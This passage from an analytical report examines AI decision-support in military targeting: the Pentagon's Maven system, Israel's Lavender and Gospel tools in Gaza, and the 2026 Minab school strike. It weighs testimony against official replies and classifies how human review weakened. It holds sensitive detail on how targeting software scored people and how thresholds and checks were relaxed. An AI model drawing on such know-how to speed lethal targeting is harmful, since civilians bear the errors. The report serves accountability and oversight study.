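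Lopez reports that Hegseth calls this "data hoarding" and a national security risk. The word implies a motive, which cannot be inferred from the existence of a spreadsheet alone. A supply officer might keep one because it suits the job, because classification rules make sharing difficult, or because the unit wants to hide from its superiors how little ammunition it has. Only the last reason is an interest in hoarding. Under the January memorandum, an office that refuses the AI office's request for data has seven days to justify the refusal. Researchers could use those written justifications to distinguish between these reasons, if officials stated their real ones.

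Other offices can delay software by withholding permission. Approval to run a new system on a military network can take up to 18 months, according to ExecutiveGov. The officials who grant it may face blame for a security breach and get little credit for a quick approval, which gives them a reason for caution unrelated to the quality of targeting. Congress can also cause delays. Demarest (2022) reported in *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says* that it held up an earlier attempt to divide Maven among several offices.

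Lawyers and intelligence staff have their own reasons to defend their checks. The J-2's influence depends partly on its control of target folders, and a headquarters that dropped legal review would need fewer lawyers. An office that would lose posts if a check were removed is likely to object, and its objection can protect a human-control policy even if the motive is selfish. But this interest protects the office's place in the process more than the quality of its work, since a legal section could keep its signature on every file while spending only twenty seconds on each.

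Faster procedures can also be explained without selfish motives. Probasco believes that Maven is growing "because people like it", and staff who once worked in eight or nine systems have good reason to like it. Commanders may also want faster strikes on enemy artillery to protect their troops from its fire.

### How to show that an interest changed a procedure

A researcher would first need dated copies of the SOP from before and after the change, or logs if the practice was unwritten. The researcher would then need evidence of what the people who changed it stood to gain at the time. An email in which an officer asks to shorten the review because the cell's output looks poor would be strong evidence. Interviews years later would be weaker, since officers tend to remember having operational reasons for their own choices while attributing their rivals' choices to self-interest.

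Without such an email, a comparison between units could help. Suppose that from January some headquarters get funding according to their number of targets, while others with the same software get a fixed sum. The average review then falls from five minutes to two in the first group and from five to four in the second. The one-minute drop in both groups may come from better software. The funding rule probably caused the first group's further two-minute drop, as long as the groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. A war that involved only one group would spoil the comparison, which makes Central Command's figures for 2026 hard to use. The evidence that the funding rule shortened reviews would be much stronger if they grew longer again once the rule ended.

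Ukraine may be the easiest place to try this. Officials changed the points at known times, and the President of Ukraine has said that the military recorded nearly 820,000 drone strikes in a single year. Researchers with access to those records could compare units inside and outside the scheme before and after the points awarded for a soldier doubled. To learn anything about AI-DSS, they would also need to know which targets software proposed, how many of those the crews rejected, and whether anyone had looked at the evidence first.

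Proof that money or status influenced a change to the review would not always show that someone had overridden the procedure. For example, a commander with the authority to change the rule might shorten the review to win a bigger budget, which would be an authorised change made for a bad reason.

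## Israeli targeting in Gaza: testimony and official replies

The dispute over Israeli targeting in Gaza is more specific than the published accounts of Maven, which leave out what a click on "accept" did and which rule applied to it. It is largely about whether an analyst examined the evidence before the army treated a man as a Hamas fighter and bombed the house he was in. The most detailed testimony is in *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and its sister publication, Local Call. He interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and had worked with AI that generated targets. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied much of what they told him.

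### What each tool did

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other structures as targets. The Washington Post describes it as a system that combines estimates from many algorithms and gives analysts the coordinates of tunnels, rockets and other targets. An analyst vets each proposal, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the "target bank", the army's store of researched targets. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to find 50 new targets a year in Gaza, and that the software generated 100 a day.

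Lavender was also used for target development, but to identify people. The officers said it gave almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, an allied group. Developers trained it on data about known members to find people who resembled them. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or frequently changing phones or addresses could raise a person's score. Anyone who scored above a threshold became a potential target.

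Staff used Where's Daddy? at a later step, when they already had a name and needed a location. It tracked listed people and alerted an officer when one of them entered the family home. Nothing in the officers' descriptions suggests that it reassessed whether the person was a militant, so it would have carried forward any mistake in the list. It also affected how many relatives a strike would kill, because the alert came when the person was at home. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes another tool, which uses cell-tower data to monitor evacuation.

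### The six officers' account

The well-known figure of 20 seconds comes from one senior officer, identified only as B. He said he spent about that long on each target and handled dozens a day. In that time he checked from the voice that the person Lavender had marked was a man. Staff assumed that the armed groups had no women in their ranks, so a woman's voice meant the software had probably made a mistake. If the target was a man, B. had permission to bomb him, subject to an estimate of civilian harm.

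The 20 seconds therefore covered only one of the steps before a strike. But the officers said that for junior targets this step was the only check on whether the software had identified the right person, and it could not protect a civilian man. According to B., who said he had "zero added value as a human", most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man.

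The officers traced this routine to a test. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and judged that it had correctly identified an affiliation with Hamas in 90 per cent of them. The army then approved the software for general use, and officers no longer had to look at the underlying intelligence. If the sample contained 300 people, the true rate was probably between 86 and 93 per cent. That uncertainty matters less than the test's use of "affiliation", which is broader than membership of the armed wing. A source who had worked with the developers said that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants.

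The result also applied only to the threshold in use when staff drew the sample. B. said that on days without enough targets they attacked at a lower threshold, and that superiors shouted, "Bring us more targets." Suppose 5,000 people score above 90 and 10 per cent of them, or 500, are not militants. Lowering the threshold to 80 adds 5,000 people, of whom 30 per cent, or 1,500, are not militants. The error rate doubles to 20 per cent, or 2,000 mistakes among 10,000 people, although the software has not changed. B. said Lavender marked 37,000 people at its peak.

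Two officers said that the army also set a fixed limit on how many civilians a strike on a junior militant could kill. One put the limit at 20 and the other at 15. For strikes on some battalion and brigade commanders, the army accepted more than 100 civilian deaths.

The officers disagreed on some points. One, E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and ended mainly to save bombs. Another said that a few weeks later, as ground troops entered Gaza, staff put everyone Lavender had marked into the tracking software. Both accounts can't be true of the whole army, but each may be accurate for the officer's own unit. Some officers also saw merit in the software. B. trusted it more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago", and another thought it made sense to save analysts' time for senior targets.

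### The army's account

In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF said that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" that cross-references intelligence sources to keep information on militants up to date, and said that being listed in it did not make anyone a confirmed target. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the army's own further restrictions. Commanders must then assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm of each strike. The army rejected any claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

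Nadav Shoshani, an army spokesman, said that deciding whether to attack is a separate process from identifying targets. He said that an intelligence officer and a field commander must both approve every intelligence target, Space War reported. In June 2024, the IDF published a longer statement, last updated in October 2026, that presents big-data processing as a way to make military activity more precise (IDF, 2024).

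The denial that any software predicts who is a militant is the weakest part of this account. In a lecture at Tel Aviv University in 2023, before the war, the head of an army data-science centre described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said his staff ranked the results and set a threshold, though he stressed that people make the final decisions. The army does not seem to dispute the scale of the work. In November 2023 it acknowledged "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", according to an interview with Abraham archived in the AI Incident Database.

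Most of the other statements describe what directives require. These statements and the officers' testimony can both be accurate if the directives existed but some units ignored them. Abraham's *'Lavender'* follows a strike from the first identification to its aftermath, and the army's replies cover most of the same steps.

| Step | The officers' account for junior targets | The army's account |
|---|---|---|
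| Identifying a person | Staff treated a high Lavender score almost as an order | Analysts consult a database, which is not a list of people to attack |
| Checking the identification | Someone checked that the person was male | An analyst independently verifies each target |
| Finding the person | Software sent an alert when he came home. Officers did not always check again before the strike, which could be hours later | Staff review targets before strikes. The replies do not discuss tracking software |
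| Choosing a weapon | Unguided bombs, to save more expensive ones | Staff choose munitions to suit the target and its surroundings, and most munitions used are precision-guided |
| Estimating civilian harm | Software took the number of prewar residents and subtracted the share thought to have left the neighbourhood | Staff use several methods and sources to get the most accurate estimate possible |
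| Weighing that harm | A fixed limit of 15 or 20 civilians, with no case-by-case judgement | Commanders assess each strike individually |
| Assessing the result | Nobody checked who had died | The army investigates exceptional incidents |

### What later reporting confirmed and changed

+972 had shared its officers' accounts with The Guardian (Fortune, 2024), so the newspaper's April 2024 article did not independently confirm them. The New York Times published stronger evidence that December. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) drew on dozens of military records and the newspaper's interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, over 25 of whom had helped to vet, approve or strike targets.

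Kingsley confirmed the limit of 20 and traced it to an order that military leaders issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023. The order let mid-ranking officers strike even the lowest-ranking fighters and risk up to 20 civilians each time. Before the war, officers could sometimes risk five civilians and only rarely ten or more. A second order, on 8 October, capped the number of civilians that strikes could endanger at 500 a day, but the army removed the cap two days later. From 5 November, officers needed special permission to endanger more than ten civilians in a strike on a low-ranking militant who posed no imminent threat to troops. The army acknowledged that its rules of engagement had changed and said that its methods remained lawful.

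The order of 7 October came about two weeks before the reported approval of Lavender, so the software cannot have caused the higher limit, although it made the limit apply to many more strikes by supplying more junior targets. The other officer's figure of 15 does not match any of the four official risk levels Kingsley lists, which have limits of 0, 5, 10 and 20. However, The Washington Post cites Breaking the Silence, an Israeli human rights group, which also gave a figure of about 15 from soldiers' testimonies. Some units may have had their own limit below the official maximum.

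Kingsley reports that at least eight officers said the amount of verification for individual targets depended on the unit. Some units would confirm a person as a militant only after hearing him talk about his role in Hamas's armed wing, while three officers said that in other units a listing in Lavender was enough. The army denied that this was its policy and said that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone. Part of Kingsley's account supports the army, as 16 soldiers and officials said that Lavender was one of several databases that listed suspected militants' phone numbers and home addresses.

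Additional witnesses have now described the pressure for more targets. Eleven officers and officials told Kingsley that the air force used up much of its prewar target bank within days. Five said the army encouraged many intelligence officers to propose a certain number of targets each day.

Kingsley also confirmed that the army used a simple method to estimate how many civilians were present. Staff divided Gaza into 620 sectors, used phone signals to estimate the share of residents remaining in each, and usually assumed that the same share remained in any given building. The method badly undercounted people when displaced relatives moved in together. Sixteen people had lived in the Malaka family's house on the edge of Gaza City before the war. If 80 per cent of the neighbourhood had left, the formula would have given about three people. Two surviving brothers said that 52 people were inside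 when the army struck the house on 16 November 2023, and that at least 42 died. The army said it was aiming at a tunnel, so the strike is not an example of Lavender misidentifying a person.

The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the software and reported much longer review times. Many analysts had to vet recommendations from Gospel and Lavender, and the vetting could take from three minutes to five hours. But the newspaper also reported that, at the start of the war, the army cut the number of pieces of intelligence from human sources that staff needed to confirm a Lavender prediction from two to one. One person said that cutting the work in half was acceptable in wartime, but that "then they sometimes cut all the work". Another said that at certain times staff only had to confirm that the target was male.

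Senior commanders could not tell from their reports whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a human source. Approval by a field commander is a weaker safeguard if the commander cannot tell which targets need a closer look.

Later reporting adds more detail about casualties than about how targets were reviewed. +972 Magazine's *Bomb the area, gas the tunnels* draws on accounts from 15 officers in military intelligence and the Shin Bet security service, and describes approvals for more than 100 civilian deaths in attacks on senior commanders. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* compares the death toll with a classified list of about 8,900 militants whom the army believed it had killed. The percentage depends on how complete that list was. It also cannot separate the effects of software from those of permissive rules, heavy bombs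 or poor estimates of who was inside. In Ynet's *Seconds that save lives*, the army describes newer tools that help plan strikes and assess damage, and says that AI does not replace people entirely.

### Were the reports of seconds-long reviews wrong?

Kahn and colleagues write in a footnote that the early reports of decisions in seconds were "likely incorrect". In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. They cite only the Washington Post investigation.

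The newspaper's range of three minutes to five hours is evidence that not every review took seconds. But the same article describes times when the only check was that the target was male, which closely matches B.'s account. The evidence indicates that some units reviewed some targets very briefly, while others took minutes or hours. Nobody outside the army knows how many targets fell into each group.

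Their point about commanders is better supported, but it doesn't contradict the testimony. The six officers also described an error rate the army had measured and accepted. If that is true, B. approved targets quickly because his superiors had decided that a closer look was not worth the time, not because he trusted a machine too much. The Israeli personnel in Shereshevsky's experiment were sceptical of software, and a sceptical officer under these instructions might have approved the same men.

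The army may have had time to review Lavender's selections more thoroughly. The Washington Post reported that about 300 soldiers staffed the centre that produced targets around the clock. If a third of them were on duty at any moment and did nothing but review Lavender's selections, about 100 soldiers would have been reviewing them at all times.

| Time per person | Time to review all 37,000 |
|---|---|
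| 20 seconds | About 2 hours |
| 3 minutes | About 18 hours |
| 1 hour | About 15 days |
| 5 hours | About 77 days |

In practice the staff also vetted buildings, and many of them may not have been analysts. Still, staff numbers alone would not have forced anyone to spend only 20 seconds on each person. Spending an hour on each would have caused a delay of weeks, which commanders who feared further attacks may have been unwilling to accept.

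### Applying the four-part test

Military leaders authorised the change in permitted casualty levels. Kingsley's team checked their order with officers who knew its content, and the army accepts that the rules changed. This does not make the strikes lawful, since the high command cannot waive the duty to take precautions or the ban on excessive civilian harm, but officers who stayed within the limit were not undermining the army's policy on casualties. However, an officer who treated any number up to 20 as acceptable without considering the value of the target would have complied only nominally with the requirement to weigh each strike individually. Kingsley also reports that air force staff sometimes skipped a required second check on how many civilians were present, which would be a breach if it happened regularly.

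**The confidence threshold** involves two decisions, the reported approval of Lavender after the test and the daily lowering of the threshold. The approval would be an authorised change if it came from leaders with power over the identification rules. The officers' account implies that it did, but no order has become public and the army denies that such a policy existed. The daily lowering is harder to classify. It was part of the authorised change if the approval allowed it, a gap if nobody had fixed a minimum score, and a breach if a unit went below a fixed minimum. One officer said that he once added about 1,200 people to the tracking software on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen, and that senior leaders did not make such decisions. His example concerns tracking rather than Lavender's threshold, but it shows how much junior staff could decide.

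The individual review is the most likely case of nominal compliance. The army says its directives required an independent examination throughout. If so, an officer who listened for a male voice and approved the target had reviewed it in name only, since the check could not show whether the man was a fighter.

Whether this was also an override depends on where the practice came from. The officers said they were essentially asked to treat Lavender's output as an order. If leaders with authority over the directive had told them to skip the examination, the short check would be an authorised change, and the army's replies would describe a rule that it had suspended. If the directive still applied and units shortened the work to meet demands for more targets, the short check would be an override. Practice varied between units, which suggests a local routine, because a general waiver would probably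 have made practice more uniform. But commanders could also have waived the rule for only some units.

Of the cuts that The Washington Post describes, going from two human sources to one looks like a decision by someone in authority, while going from one to none may have been a shortcut.

### What testimony can establish and which records would settle the rest

The testimony makes it likely that some units carried out very short checks. B. described his own conduct, which reflected badly on him, and people who spoke to two other newspapers described similar practices. However, the same officers may have spoken to more than one publication, so the number of separate witnesses is uncertain. People who contact journalists may also be unusually troubled by what they saw. Sincere witnesses can misremember figures, as the Vincennes inquiry showed, and an officer in one operations room cannot know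 how often something happened across an army.

Anonymous testimony is even weaker evidence of what the rules said and where they came from. An officer may know what his commander told him but not whether the high command approved it. The army has this information, but its spokesmen have published conclusions without the supporting documents. According to *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, nobody can fully judge the claims unless the IDF gives access to its systems.

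Four sets of records would settle most of the dispute:

- The directives on identifying targets, with every amendment and waiver from October 2023 to January 2024. These would show whether an independent examination was compulsory for junior targets on a given day, and who could waive it.
- Approval logs that show when each officer opened a file, which recordings or images they viewed and when they approved it.
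- The history of Lavender's threshold, with the name and rank of whoever changed it, and the results of the accuracy test.
- Files that superiors sent back because an analyst had relied on Lavender alone. The army says that superiors would have overruled such analysts, so if units did this often, there should be many of these files.

Suppose the logs showed that one unit approved 400 men as targets on 1 November 2023, and that for 350 of them nobody had opened any intelligence except a voice recording. If the directive still required an examination and no waiver existed, the unit would have complied in name only. The same pattern over several weeks and changes of shift would make an override likely. If the logs instead showed that analysts had studied most of the files earlier, the army's account would be right for that unit, and B.'s 20 seconds would have been a final confirmation.

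Kingsley reports that a panel appointed by the army's chief of staff was investigating hundreds of strikes. The panel could ask for the approval logs, but the army will decide whether outsiders see them. Some other evidence may never have been collected. The officers said the army stopped checking who had died in strikes on junior targets, and without those checks, even a complete set of logs could not show how often the man Lavender had marked was in the house.

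## The strike on the Minab school

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran near the Strait of Hormuz. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Pentagon investigators have since examined targeting files, computer logs and other records of a kind that outsiders lack for Gaza, but the Pentagon has not published their report. Most of what the public knows about the causes comes from anonymous officials.

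The air strikes began at 9:45 a.m. local time, according to Bethune (2026) in The American Prospect, and by 10 a.m., school staff were reportedly calling parents to fetch their children. The missiles hit a little less than an hour later, before many of the families arrived. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 teachers killed, more than the Bloomberg figures above. The US government had not confirmed a death toll when it opened its formal investigation in March.

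### Anonymous accounts and public statements

Bloomberg published the fullest account, which the Los Angeles Times carried as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. Bloomberg's reporters spoke to officials directly involved in the inquiry and to more than two dozen other people, who described targeting procedures or gave background. CNN separately cited three people familiar with the targeting process. The two accounts agree on much, but the same people may have spoken to both outlets. The sources may also have an interest in who is blamed, since intelligence staff would rather hear that commanders ignored warnings, and commanders would rather hear that the intelligence was bad.

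American officials have said little on the record about the cause. Stewart and Ali, in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*, quote Hegseth as saying in the first week that "we, of course, never target civilian targets". President Trump at first blamed Iran, which is not known to have Tomahawks. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* reports that on 13 March Hegseth announced an investigation led by a general from outside Central Command (Centcom) and promised to share the truth "when we have it". Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* quotes Trump as saying in June, "Mistakes are made. War is nasty." A month later he told Fox News that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what happened.

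Officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for several months. In mid-October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that advisers to Hegseth had told Pentagon staff it would not appear before the elections. The Pentagon said publicly that the investigation was still going on. That could matter legally, because the House's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to give a committee the final report within 30 days of its completion, and the 30 days would not start while the inquiry stayed formally open. According to a 22 November summary by the Russian site 72news.ru, The Atlantic noted that the Pentagon had still not given the reasons for the strike.

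### From Guard compound to first-day target

The building was once part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful of Iran's armed forces. The history below comes from Bloomberg and from CNN's account as relayed by IBTimes UK's *'Maximum Lethality, Not Tepid Legality'*.

| Date | Evidence about the site | Effect on the main targeting record |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Satellite images show the building and the base in one compound | The site has a military label |
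| 2016 to 2017 | A fence or wall and separate entrances divide the school from the base | None |
| 2018 | Images show bright walls, a football pitch and play markings | None |
| 2019 | An analyst notes the changes in a system not connected to the main database | None |
| December 2025 | Images show dozens of people in the courtyard | None |
| February 2026 | Staff feed the site into Maven as a Guard facility | It becomes a recommended target for the first day |

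The school also had its own website, so anyone searching for schools in Minab could have found it. But the targeting staff started from a record that described a military site.

Centcom officers created the strike coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to New York Times reporting quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money (2026). The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports that the newspaper also found that targeting officials had relied on images about seven years old that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the table, because images from 2019 should have shown walls that were complete by 2017. The images may have been older than reported, or their viewers may not have recognised what they showed.

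Admiral Cooper told Congress in May that the school was on "an active [Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps] cruise missile base", according to Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing*. His claim had some basis, as the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that online maps showed living quarters for a missile unit about 165 yards away, inside the Guard compound. Some of the pupils were officers' children. Neither fact makes the school a lawful target, and a wall had separated it from the base for about a decade.

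The missiles seem to have hit the building they were aimed at rather than missing a target next door, which would mean the error came before the launch. Sources told The Washington Post that the school building was on an American target list, according to its story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). A United Nations fact-finding mission also concluded that the school was "the intended point of impact".

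Centcom's planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and the Guard's navy was high on their list. In past conflicts, staff had taken hours to list proposed targets and assess how each one served the operation's aims. The officials Bloomberg cited said that Maven cut much of this work to several minutes. They did not say that the whole review took minutes, and the Minab file still had to pass through later stages.

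Those stages should have given several more people a chance to notice the wrong label. But extra reviewers help little if they all start from the same record. A lawyer who reads that a building houses a naval unit, for example, has little reason to ask whether children are there. The investigators found that the staff involved were highly confident that the site was a Guard facility.

### Warnings in the databases

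CNN's sources said that once Trump had decided on war, analysts had to update information on thousands of Iranian sites and ran out of time. The two main targeting databases, the older Modernized Integrated Database and a newer AI platform called MARS, displayed warnings that intelligence on Iranian targets needed updating before use. Antena 3's *Culisele atacului american*, a Romanian report of the CNN story, adds that a senior officer had to approve any target with such a warning before it joined the target list. Two of the sources said that senior commanders went ahead despite the warnings for "expediency". Centcom declined to comment because of the investigation.

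The analysts had updated records for mobile missile sites and aircraft first and left fixed sites, including this one, for later. This order makes sense for checking locations, because launchers move, but a building's use can change even though its location doesn't. According to Antena 3, the first group was also supposed to contain the targets that American forces would probably hit earliest, yet missiles hit the school within about an hour of the first bombs.

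As a hypothetical example of the scale of the work, if 3,000 records each took half an hour to check, 50 analysts would need 30 hours each, or about four working days. Commanders could also have kept any site with an outdated record off the first day's list and attacked it later. Having fewer targets on the morning when surprise mattered most would have been a real military disadvantage, but a fixed site would still have been there the following week.

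### What staff expected Maven to catch

Some Centcom staff relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, according to officials cited by Bloomberg. Why they expected this is unclear, but Maven combines more than 150 data inputs, and users may have assumed that it compared them, as the CSET analysts warned they might. But software can only detect contradictions between sources it receives. If the analyst's 2019 note never reached Maven, all the inputs about Minab may have agreed with one another.

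Palantir's spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for the data in Maven or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that nothing showed its software had caused the error. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality, but added that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them. Palantir may well be right about the contract, but an analyst on a shift has probably never read it. The company employs former senior officers with high-level clearances inside Centcom's headquarters in Tampa to keep the software running. They could have corrected the misunderstanding if they knew about it, but no published account shows that they did.

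At Minab, staff seem to have taken the absence of an alert as a sign that the record was sound. This is a different kind of automation bias from the one in the aircraft experiments, where participants saw advice and could disagree with it. None of those experiments tested how people respond when a system gives no alert.

According to CNN, however, the databases did display warnings. The warnings may not have carried over into Maven, or they may have disappeared once a senior officer approved the target. In either case, staff later in the process would have seen no warnings and might reasonably have thought that somebody had resolved the problem. Or the warnings may have stayed visible and people ignored them. The inquiry could use its computer logs to determine which of these happened.

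### The review that did not take place

Civilian harm mitigation (CHM) staff map where civilians are before an attack and propose less dangerous ways to strike. Hegseth cut these teams by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people across the department, according to Bloomberg. Centcom's team went from ten people to one. No CHM staff reviewed the Minab site. The officials attributed this partly to the cuts and partly to a decision to leave the group out of planning and operations. CHM reviews were not mandatory but had become routine in recent years.

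Turse (2026), in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, describes an unreleased Pentagon report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, the department's main office for protecting civilians. The center's staff fell from 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year. The center also scrapped a database of civilian harm records and developed an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. Two officials told Turse that the remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as Minab. Wes Bryant, who led the center's harm assessments until the department pushed him out, thinks Hegseth kept a few staff so he could claim to follow the law.

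Hegseth made the cuts against the advice of senior officers, Rose and Allam (2026) report in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*. They add that the reaction since then may lead to the programme's partial restoration. Just Security also links the weakening of legal oversight to Hegseth's removal of the military's top lawyers in 2025. His overhaul of legal offices, ordered in March 2026, came after the strike and so cannot have contributed to it.

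In *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), current and former officials said the programme would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed across the past year's operations, but officials cited by Bloomberg were unsure whether it would have made a difference in this strike. Someone whose job was to look for civilians would have had a good chance of spotting the play markings or the separate entrance, but only if they had reached the file. At an hour per site and twelve hours a day, the one remaining officer would have needed 83 days to review the 1,000 sites on the first-day list and had no chance of finishing. The old team of ten would have needed more than eight days, so it could have covered the whole list only by starting early, although it might have begun with sites in towns.

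### Bad data, AI, tempo or a missing check

The wrong record was clearly a cause, since a correct one would have kept the school off the list. But it does not explain why nobody caught the error. Military databases always contain some outdated entries, and target validation exists partly to find them. The Minab record had also been wrong for almost nine years, but it led to no deaths until it was used to plan an attack in 2026.

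The evidence against the software is weaker. Nobody has shown that Maven misread an image or invented the military label, which came from the intelligence database. Artificial Bureaucracy's *Kill Chain*, an essay on the strike, recalls that journalists first asked whether Anthropic's Claude had picked the school, and blames bureaucratic machinery instead. Unnamed sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* hold people responsible. An older case supports these accounts by showing that such a mistake can happen without machine learning. In May 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because staff had the wrong location for a Yugoslav arms agency. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, told Congress that the databases meant to catch such a mistake did not have the embassy's new address. An intelligence officer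 had doubts about the target, but the strike went ahead.

Even if people were to blame, the way they used the software could still have contributed to the strike. Defense One (2026) argued in March that Maven lets targeting move faster than humans can validate it. The officials' account supports the narrower claim that Maven reduced the time needed to prepare the list and gave some staff a reason to think a machine had checked the data. If those staff would otherwise have checked the dates themselves, the software contributed to the deaths even though it worked as designed.

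The ordered pace explains why analysts ran out of time and why commanders might have accepted old intelligence. Officials told both news organisations about the pressure, and CNN's sources said senior Pentagon leaders repeatedly demanded targets. However, the United States chose when to start the war. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that "a rush to hit pre-planned targets just isn't the same thing" as haste in an emergency, when an attack leaves no time to plan. Commanders could answer that a slower start would have exposed their ships and bases to Iranian missiles, which may justify rushing strikes on launchers but is a poor argument for rushing the strike on this building.

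The causes probably depended on one another. The tempo made it harder to correct the record, the expectation about Maven made correction seem less urgent, and the cuts removed people who might have looked at the site for a different reason. The missing review is the hardest to weigh, because nobody can know what it would have found. Investigators could better judge the role of tempo by examining other first-day targets with outdated records. If staff caught most errors at sites where they had more time, tempo would be the better explanation, but if they missed just as many there, the way they checked would more likely be the problem.

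### The duty to verify

The UN fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to conclude that the United States had not done "everything feasible to verify" its target before attacking, as the law requires. It thought the failure "went beyond negligence". According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the mission classed this strike and one that killed 22 people in the town of Lamerd as the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The mission's report is not binding. A White House spokeswoman, quoted in Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, replied that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes. She did not address how the United States had verified the target.

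The phrase "beyond negligence" matters because an honest mistake, even a careless one, is not normally a war crime. On this point CNN's account may be more damaging than Bloomberg's, because a commander who sees a warning and goes ahead has made a different kind of error from one who never learns that a record is out of date. But a general warning about hundreds of old records is not the same as knowing that one of the sites is a school. *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) examined the legal question in November from the available evidence, without the Pentagon's report.

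### A routine that leaders removed

Centcom's SOPs are not public, so the classifications below depend on what unnamed officials said about the rules.

| Failure | What is known about the rule | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| The main record stayed wrong for years | Old intelligence needed updating before use, but no deadline for regular updates is public | Gap, unless analysts missed a required review |
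| The 2019 note did not reach the main database | No public rule on passing on such notes | Gap, or a breach if analysts had to forward corrections and regularly did not |
| Commanders accepted targets despite warnings | A senior officer had to approve them | Authorised change if the officer had the power to accept the risk and did so knowingly. Nominal compliance if the officer approved them without considering the risk |
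| Staff left the search for stale data to Maven | No public SOP says who had to do it | Gap, or an override if staff regularly skipped a required check |
| Preparation time shrank | The administration ordered a massive opening attack | Authorised change |
| No CHM review took place | Routine, but not mandatory | Authorised change |

News reports use the word in its everyday sense when they say that commanders "overrode" the warnings. If the procedure let a senior officer accept old intelligence, using that power was not an override as defined here. An officer's approval of a long list at once is harder to classify. The requirement presumably exists so that someone weighs the risk of using an old record, and a single signature for 500 targets would meet its wording without anyone weighing that risk. Even then, pressure from above would be at least as much a cause as habit.

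Reliance on Maven is the most plausible example of an override. It would count as one only if written procedures required staff to check the age of the intelligence and evidence showed that they regularly left this check to the software without permission. The officials spoke only of "some" personnel and gave no figures, so the practice might have been widespread or might have appeared only in the last days before the war.

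The published evidence therefore points mainly to decisions by leaders. They set the tempo, reportedly accepted the old intelligence, and cut the staff who used to look for civilians. The CHM review was a routine that, in this case, supported the policy. Because nobody had made it mandatory, leaders could remove it without repealing a rule, and a headquarters could skip it without breaking one. If an order had required a CHM signature for each first-day target, someone would have had to sign a waiver or delay the strike.

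Pentagon policy also still required people to select all targets, according to Defense One, and nothing published suggests that software approved this one. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. In the Minab strike, several people probably approved the target and believed the information in the record.

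### The checks added to Maven

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that "re-review underlying intelligence" for anything that would disqualify a target and for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reported in September that Centcom had also tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. It gave no figures on how many errors the new checks find or miss.

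Maven now does roughly what staff had wrongly assumed it already did. This could prevent a similar error if the software can read notes like the one from 2019, or compare a record with recent images. But staff now have more reason to rely on Maven to find stale intelligence, and they may check files without an alert less carefully. Palantir has also said that it is not responsible for finding intelligence deficiencies, so it is unclear who would answer for an error that the new functions miss.

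According to CNN, the databases displayed plenty of warnings in February, but commanders went ahead. Another alert will change little if a senior officer can dismiss it along with hundreds of others. A stricter SOP could block each flagged target until a named person has checked a recent image and recorded what the building is used for. Planted errors, such as a record that still lists a clinic as the barracks it used to be, would test both the software and the staff.

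## Cases where orders or redesign changed the routine

The tighter procedures that followed the Minab strike will help only if staff change how they work. Troops in Afghanistan did so in 2009, when their commander told them to call in fewer air strikes on houses. Many disliked the order, but civilian deaths from air strikes still fell sharply.

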